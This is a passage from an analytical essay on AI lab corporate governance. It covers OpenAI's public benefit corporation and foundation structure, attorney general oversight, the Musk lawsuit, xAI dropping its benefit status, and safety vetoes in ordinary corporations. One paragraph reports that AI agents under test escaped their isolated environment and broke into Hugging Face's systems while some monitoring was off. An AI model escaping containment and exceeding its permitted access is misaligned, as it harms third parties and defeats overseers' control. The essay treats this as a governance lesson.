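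| **What the attorneys general can do** | Act against the nonprofit's directors if they let the business abandon the mission | Supervise how the nonprofit uses its votes | Supervise the foundation's use of its powers, and enforce the 2025 commitments |
| **Which investors can sue for the mission** | Those with rights under the contract | Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold | Stockholders who meet the threshold, including the foundation |

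The attorneys general therefore lost direct authority over most business decisions but gained written promises they can enforce in court. San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes under the California memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree. Unlike Delaware's PBC statute, the memorandum also gives the state regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and requires the PBC to publish a report on its mission every year.

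The memorandum records that the charter contains the mission-only rule, but it contains no separate promise that directors will obey the rule every time. If the PBC's board released a dangerous model for profit, an attorney general would therefore have a clearer case against the foundation's directors, who owe their duties to the mission and could have stopped the release.

Investors also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the PBC's charter, a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove directors, although stockholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining stock has to support it. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 15%, about 78% would be enough. The foundation would appoint the replacements, so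 investors could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not choose the next one.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The power to overrule a company's board is a weaker check when the people who hold it also sit on that board. At the closing, OpenAI listed eight foundation directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the PBC's meetings as an observer. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid fragmented governance.

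A director who serves on both boards has to weigh stockholders' interests in one meeting and may have to ignore them in the next. The California memorandum requires annual training on the difference. Ellen Aprill, whose work on OpenAI's earlier structure found that Altman held the real power, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

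Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) treated this as encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Requests that met no resistance also can't show what would happen if Altman and the staff strongly objected, as they did in November 2023.

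A security failure in the summer of 2026 exposed a different weakness. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and some of its monitoring tools had not been running on those tests. The models had not yet reached the stage at which a committee decides whether to halt a release. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

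The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no sign that the foundation had hired staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's internal rules, Altman or someone acting in his place normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to learn of a problem before it can intervene. Weiss argues more generally that outsiders with good motives may know too little to make better decisions than the insiders they oversee.

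Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the PBC's board. The attorneys general had required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and Not For Private Gain had complained earlier that month that OpenAI had not yet named one.

*Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That claim is easiest to defend for safety decisions, because OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when making them, while Anthropic's directors may balance profit against other interests. But most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board.

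### From capped profits to a fixed share

Everyone with a stake in OpenAI now owns stock with no cap on returns. At the closing, the foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The nonprofit previously had a stake of about 2%, according to press reports from 2023, plus everything above the other owners' caps. Whether it gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't published the caps, so suppose they limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total.

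| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the foundation does better under the new terms unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. It does far worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once hoped. The table leaves out dilution from new share sales and the warrant, which would narrow the gap only after a very large rise in the share price. The exchange gave the foundation more money in ordinary outcomes, but investors now get most of the gains in the extraordinary outcomes that the caps were meant for.

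The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. Not For Private Gain reports that Microsoft's rights had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market, and that the restructuring ended this exclusion.

### Lawsuits from outside the company

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, challenged the change in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain. Such a claim rests on charitable trust law, so it doesn't require the donor to own company stock. In March 2025, the judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued.

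The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on May 18, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

By law, Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when that period began. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

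The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes. The verdict therefore does not endorse the new structure. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

People who never gave OpenAI money need other grounds to sue. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier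 AI Development* (2026).

California's unfair competition law lets a court order a company to stop a practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, but doesn't have to own stock. The law applies to every kind of company, so the plaintiffs could sue two PBCs alongside companies with no public benefit status. They still have to persuade a judge that building advanced AI is itself unlawful or unfair, which is a much broader claim than that one board balanced competing interests badly. In the delayed-model example, if the plaintiffs could show that releasing the model broke this law, a court could order the lab to wait regardless of what its charter said.

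### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and said that OpenAI wanted to put AI safety first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). By December 1, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

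Safety may not be OpenAI's only reason to delay its IPO. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected.

As with Anthropic, a stock market listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the minimum stake needed to sue would fall from $25 billion to $2 million.

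The foundation's power to appoint directors should survive a listing, because the PBC can't weaken it without the foundation's approval. But the foundation could agree to weaken it if new investors demanded that, and most of the people deciding would also be directors of the PBC seeking the investors' money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will continue after the listing.

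### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk formed xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 9, 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

The change drew so little notice that others kept calling xAI a PBC. The Cyprus Mail explainer listed it among existing PBCs in January 2025. In May 2025, a year after xAI stopped being a PBC, Altman cited it and Anthropic in his letter to OpenAI's employees as evidence that the PBC had become the standard form for companies building AGI.

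A founder who controls a private company may need little more than paperwork to give up its benefit status, and the public has no say.

OpenAI's conversion took more than a year of review and required many concessions because nonprofit law protected the assets and powers that its charity could have lost. An independent PBC such as xAI has no charity above it, so state officials have no similar reason to examine its decision to become a conventional company. OpenAI would now find it hard to make the same change quietly, since it needs the foundation's approval to change its stated public benefit, and the foundation must notify California first.

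SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation without public benefit status. Even if xAI had still been a benefit corporation and remained one as a subsidiary, SpaceX would have been its only stockholder, so no other stockholder could have sued to enforce the public benefit or voted against dropping it.

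## Whether an ordinary corporation could do the same

OpenAI and Anthropic became PBCs, but founders who want to protect the public could also start with an ordinary corporation and add special terms to its charter and its contracts with investors. Weiss argues that this would usually be enough, and that PBCs and LLCs add little legal protection.

Weiss separates two problems. Stockholders who care only about profit may sue directors who put safety first, and directors who care only about profit may neglect safety. For the first, Weiss relies on the freedom the business judgment rule already gives directors, on promises by stockholders not to sue, and on venture investors' reluctance to sue founders. For the second, Weiss suggests giving a veto to someone who cares about safety.

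Directors seldom need these extra terms, because they can usually say truthfully that a safety test is good for business. The terms matter in a case like the delayed model, where directors expect testing to leave stockholders $300 million worse off.

### Promises not to sue

Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, considered whether stockholders can promise in advance not to sue directors for disloyalty. The case concerned Fugue, a cloud security startup. Funds run by two venture capital firms had invested almost $39 million in it, and by early 2021 it was short of cash and couldn't find a buyer. An investor named George Rich agreed to lead an $8 million rescue if the funds gave up their preferred stock for common stock and signed a voting agreement. In the agreement, the funds promised to support any later sale that met eight conditions and not to sue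 over it.

A potential buyer appeared within months. According to the funds' complaint, Rich and the other two remaining directors then issued more preferred stock at the old price, some of it to Rich and one of those directors, and granted all three directors large stock options. Fugue was sold for $120 million in February 2022, and the funds sued.

Laster held that the promise was valid because it covered one specific kind of transaction and the funds were experienced investors. They understood the promise, got something in return and could have refused. But a general waiver of fiduciary claims would be "a non-starter", and even a narrow promise would probably be unreasonable if a company imposed it on ordinary retail investors. No such promise can protect directors from liability for intentional wrongdoing. The funds had alleged facts suggesting bad faith, so their lawsuit went ahead.

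Weiss suggests that a startup could ask new investors to waive all future claims about directors' judgment on safety or ethics. That looks much more like the general waiver Laster ruled out than like the promise in the Fugue case. A court would be more likely to enforce a promise not to sue over a delay of up to six months to finish a listed set of tests.

Even the narrower promise would not help the directors in the delayed-model example, because they know that waiting will leave stockholders worse off. Weiss accepts that a promise not to sue can't protect directors who deliberately sacrifice stockholders' money for safety. Such a promise could spare directors a lawsuit if they honestly believed that waiting would benefit stockholders, but they would probably win that lawsuit anyway.

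The promise also binds only the people who sign it, so it would not bind someone who buys shares on a stock exchange. Hinckley Allen's *Delaware court decision highlights that covenants not to sue in drag-along provisions*, a law firm's note on the case, warns that courts might not enforce such a promise against employees who receive stock as part of their pay, and AI labs have many of them.

### Giving an outsider a veto

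A promise not to sue does not stop directors who want to release the model. Not For Private Gain objected that even a stockholder who controls a PBC can only replace its directors, not tell them what to do. Weiss replies that this default rule matters little in private startups, because they routinely depart from it. Startup charters commonly let venture investors block board decisions such as paying a dividend or buying back shares. A charter could give a safety organization a similar veto over the release of new models.

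Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in that law or the charter, so a charter can include this kind of term. Until recently, it was less clear whether a company could grant a broad veto by contract rather than in its charter.

When the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in 2014, an agreement required the approval of its founder, Kenneth Moelis, for major board decisions. He also held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund bought stock that November and sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that many of the agreement's terms, including 18 approval requirements, were void because they took too much power from the board without a charter provision allowing it.

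Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a corporation promise a current or future stockholder that it won't take certain actions, or will first get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". These don't have to be stockholders, so an AI lab could promise an investor not to release a model until an independent testing institute approves it.

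The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on January 20, 2026. It reasoned that the company could have lawfully achieved the same result by amending its charter, so the agreement was voidable rather than void, as Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed stockholders agreement adopted in violation of DGCL was voidable* explains. A void agreement never has legal effect, but a voidable one stands until someone successfully challenges it, and a court can reject a late challenge. The pension fund had waited too long, almost nine years, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*.

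The Supreme Court did not decide whether the agreement had taken too much power from the board. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the ruling will make such agreements harder to challenge in practice. A lab that signs a new agreement would rely on section 122(18), which permits most such contracts regardless of the earlier law. Weiss cites the legal scholars Gabriel Rauterberg and Sarath Sanga, who think the section lets directors hand nearly all their powers to particular stockholders by contract.

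### When keeping the promise costs stockholders money

Section 122(18) allows veto contracts but doesn't change directors' fiduciary duties to stockholders. The Delaware General Assembly stated in an explanation attached to the 2024 act that these duties apply both when directors sign such a contract and when they decide whether to perform or break it.

Directors can fairly easily defend signing a contract that restricts the company. If an investor offers an AI lab $500 million on condition that a testing institute gets a veto, the directors can reasonably decide that the money is worth the restriction. A stockholder who objected would have to overcome the business judgment rule.

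Honoring the contract may be harder to defend. Suppose the institute refuses to approve the finished model. Releasing it anyway would leave stockholders $300 million better off, before any damages for breaking the contract. The investor who negotiated the veto also owns stock, which the early release would make more valuable, so a court might find that the investor had lost nothing. Under the 2024 act, the contract can impose remedies only on the company, not on its directors. A profit-minded stockholder could therefore argue that the directors had a duty to break the contract. Weiss acknowledges this risk, which lawyers call efficient breach.

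The directors would have a good argument for keeping the promise if breaking it would scare off future investors and customers. The investor could ask a court to stop the release instead of awarding damages. But judges can refuse to enforce a contract when performing it would breach fiduciary duties, and no decision yet shows how they would treat a safety veto.

A recent settlement shows how a court challenge can weaken a veto. The founders of Goosehead Insurance had a contract that let them, as long as they held 10% of the stock, block mergers, large share issues, and decisions about top executives. In 2022 the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its shares fell more than 21% in a day. A stockholder, Mickey Dollens, sued to invalidate the vetoes.

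In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement that narrowed the founders' vetoes and lets the board act without their consent if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require this, normally after hearing their objections. Section 122(18) didn't apply because the lawsuit began before the section took effect.

If an AI lab's safety veto had the same exception, an ordinary corporation's board could argue that its duty to stockholders required it to release the model and earn the extra $300 million. That argument would be much weaker for a PBC's board, because the balancing duty would let the board wait.

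A veto in the charter is safer than one in a contract, because directors can't choose to violate the charter and pay damages. But under section 141(a), whoever takes over the board's powers through the charter also performs its duties. A stockholder could argue that a safety organization with power over releases owes stockholders the same loyalty a director does, and so may not block a profitable release to protect people outside the company. Weiss notes that it is somewhat uncertain how much of a board's authority a charter can transfer.

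### Investors who rarely sue founders

Weiss argues that, in practice, few venture investors would bring any of these lawsuits, because they want founders to offer them future deals. Weiss cites research by Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley, who found that these investors hesitate to criticize founders in public, even those they have never funded. Some anecdotes suggest they hold back even in private board meetings.

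The Fugue case is an exception, but the two venture firms sued over a sale and the directors' own stock, not over a product.

This reluctance protects a young startup, but how much depends on who owns the stock and how much they stand to lose. In the delayed-model example, waiting costs stockholders 3% of a $10 billion company, or $300 million. Three percent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading would be $52.5 billion, and an investor with a 1% stake would lose $525 million. A fund might be willing to argue with a founder to avoid a loss that large.

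Once a company is listed, a lawsuit no longer depends on its large investors. Dollens sought no damages, and the settlement allowed him a payment of only $5,000. His lawyers asked for $3.5 million and received $950,000. The lawyers had much more reason to pursue the case than he did, and unlike the large investors, they didn't need founders to bring them future deals. Stockholders in an ordinary corporation also don't have to meet the minimum holding required of a PBC's stockholders who sue over the balancing duty.

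### An ordinary corporation with a safety veto

The strongest version of Weiss's proposal would put the veto in the charter before the company sold any stock to investors. Its main terms might be:

- An independent safety trust holds one special share, which pays no dividends and has no other financial value.
- The company may not release a model above a stated level of capability, or sell itself, without the trust's written consent.
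- The trust may refuse its consent to protect the public, even if this costs stockholders money.
- Nobody can change these terms without the trust's consent.

Investors would then know about the veto when they bought their shares, and no later board would have to justify granting it. The third term is the least certain to survive a challenge, for the reason already given. Founders could strengthen it by giving the company a narrow purpose in its charter, such as developing AI models and releasing them only after independent safety tests. In the Fugue case, Laster wrote that a charter can direct fiduciary duties toward a particular purpose, and that directors may not replace that purpose with one they prefer.

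A purpose clause might also give the attorney general a role that Delaware's PBC statute does not. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, the attorney general can sue to stop a company from doing unauthorized business, and a stockholder can ask a court to stop it from acting beyond its powers. But a court might not treat the early release of one model as unauthorized business, and the clause would cover only dangers its drafters had thought of. Directors would still have to pursue the purpose for the stockholders' benefit.

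The table applies these terms to the delayed model and assumes that a court would uphold them. It compares the result with a PBC that has no special terms and with an LLC whose operating agreement puts safe AI development ahead of profit.

| Situation | Ordinary corporation with a safety veto | PBC with no special terms | LLC with a mission-first agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board wants to release the model now. | The trust can block the release. | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
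| The board wants to wait and records that stockholders will lose $300 million. The trust has already consented to the release. | Probably a breach | Allowed | Allowed, and probably required |
| The board prefers a $10 billion buyer that will finish the tests to a $10.3 billion buyer that won't. | Allowed if the trust rejects the higher bidder; otherwise a breach | Allowed, though a court might ask whether the balance was reasonable | Allowed, and probably required |

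If the board is reckless, the ordinary corporation protects the public better than the PBC because the trust can stop the release. The PBC does better when the board is careful but the trust is inattentive, since only the PBC's directors can delay the release and admit why. The ordinary corporation's directors could give the trust their test results before it decided. But if they urged the trust to refuse, knowing that stockholders would lose money, they might be accused of disloyalty just as if they had delayed the model themselves.

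Founders can also combine special terms with the PBC form. OpenAI gave its PBC a safety committee that can halt releases, which supports Weiss's point that special terms can provide powers the PBC form lacks. The example also suggests that PBC status is easy to add to a veto. If the directors and the trust may openly weigh the public's interests, stockholders have much less basis for arguing that the veto is disloyal.

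Weiss mostly addresses what directors can do today, but founders also care about how long a commitment will last. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a safety commitment durable when it conflicts sharply with profit. Venture investors' goodwill may not last after the company goes public, and the parties to a veto contract can normally agree to cancel it. A PBC's stockholders can end its status by majority vote if the board proposes it. A charter veto that nobody can remove without the holder's consent should last longer than any of these, in either an ordinary corporation or a PBC.

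### Other reasons to choose a special form

If the legal advantages are small, companies may choose a special form for other reasons. The corporate law professor Ann Lipton told the Cyprus Mail in January 2025 that the only reason to choose a benefit corporation "is the declaration to the public", and that the form has no real enforcement power.

As Lipton says, the public can't enforce the balancing duty. But the declaration has some legal value, because an ordinary corporation can't safely make the same declaration. If craigslist had been a PBC, its directors could have defended its public-service culture for its own sake, as long as that culture served the benefit named in the charter.

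Weiss also cites a 2023 article by Alanna Potter on why PBCs are relatively common among technology companies. One possible reason is that these companies compete for younger customers and employees, who may prefer a company with a social purpose. Another is that they have an unusually strong interest in preventing regulation by appearing to regulate themselves. Potter also considers whether PBC status makes long-term business plans easier to defend against stockholders, which is similar to the fiduciary reason.

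All of these motives could apply to an AI lab. It competes for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology's risks, and governments are deciding how strictly to regulate it. Public statements can't show which motive mattered most. Daniela Amodei cited both protection from lawsuits and setting employees' expectations when she explained Anthropic's choice, and a founder could sincerely hold both.

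Other evidence could help separate them:

- **Board records.** If PBC directors regularly approve decisions that they expect to cost stockholders money overall, they are using the legal freedom that the form provides. If every decision also has a business justification, they could have made the same decisions in an ordinary corporation.
- **Ownership.** Founders who own all the stock have nobody to sue them. If many of them choose the form anyway and have no plans to raise money, fear of lawsuits can't be the main reason.
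- **Hiring.** Researchers could show job candidates the same offer with and without a mention of PBC status. If more people accept when they see it, the form helps with recruitment.
- **Lobbying.** If companies cite their legal form when they argue against new rules, they are using it to discourage regulation, whatever their original reason for choosing it.

Competitors and journalists kept calling xAI a PBC after it had given up that status. This is weak evidence that the form has little value as a signal, since people who relied on it would probably have noticed the change. Job candidates and regulators may check more carefully, and a single case can't show how they behave.

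### What a special form costs a typical startup

Weiss thinks the drawbacks of these arrangements would outweigh the benefits for most startups, though the drawbacks depend heavily on which arrangement they choose. Venture investors avoid LLCs because of the tax and paperwork problems. Even an LLC that elects to be taxed as a corporation looks like a tax problem at first glance. Because a fund may consider dozens of startups for each one it backs, Weiss expects some investors to move on without reading further.

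Giving control to outsiders can also make investors pay less for their shares. Venture funds want a say over when a startup is sold, partly to block a sale at a low price and partly to get their money out of a disappointing company. Suppose a fund values a startup at $40 million before investing $10 million, which would give it 20% of the company. If a safety trust could block a sale, the fund might value the startup at $32 million instead. The same $10 million would then buy about 24%, leaving the founders and employees with a smaller share. An ordinary corporation that gave a trust the same veto would also have to sell its shares for less.

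Founders may put less effort into a company if outsiders can remove them over a debatable safety question. Capped returns may deter venture funds, and employees with capped stock may ask for higher salaries, which would leave less money for research.

The case against the PBC is weaker. Weiss concedes that investors find it much less strange than an LLC, but argues that it offers little benefit and that startups should avoid standing out for the wrong reason. Weiss compares the 707 investments in PBCs that Dorff and colleagues found with a total of about 50,000 venture investments in the same years. But the PBC number is low mostly because few founders chose the form, and Chen and Mezzanotti's findings make a large penalty unlikely.

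Another drawback of PBCs was that their directors could not be sure how courts would treat them. The 2026 ruling on the student lender MPower has reduced that uncertainty by showing that a court will dismiss a weak case early. Some experts told the Cyprus Mail that listed PBCs are easier takeover targets, because a bidder can argue that the company isn't maximizing profit. Only 19 PBCs were publicly traded in December 2023, so there has been little chance to test that claim.

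Weiss also sees a harm to society. If special structures make it harder to raise money and hire talented people, they slow down careful startups working on useful products as well as reckless ones. A structure that only some labs adopt would mainly slow those labs, so it would not produce the general slowdown that someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome. If the labs that adopt it are the more careful ones, the public could end up worse off.

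OpenAI and Anthropic could insist on unusual terms because investors badly wanted to own part of them. OpenAI started with famous founders and researchers, and Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the size of typical ones. An unknown startup that asked for the same terms would probably lose its investors to a competitor.

A lab can lose this bargaining power as it needs more money. OpenAI had lost it by 2024, when investors pressed the company to drop its profit caps. Anthropic still had bargaining power when it listed its shares, but it was not asking new stockholders to accept a limit on their profits.
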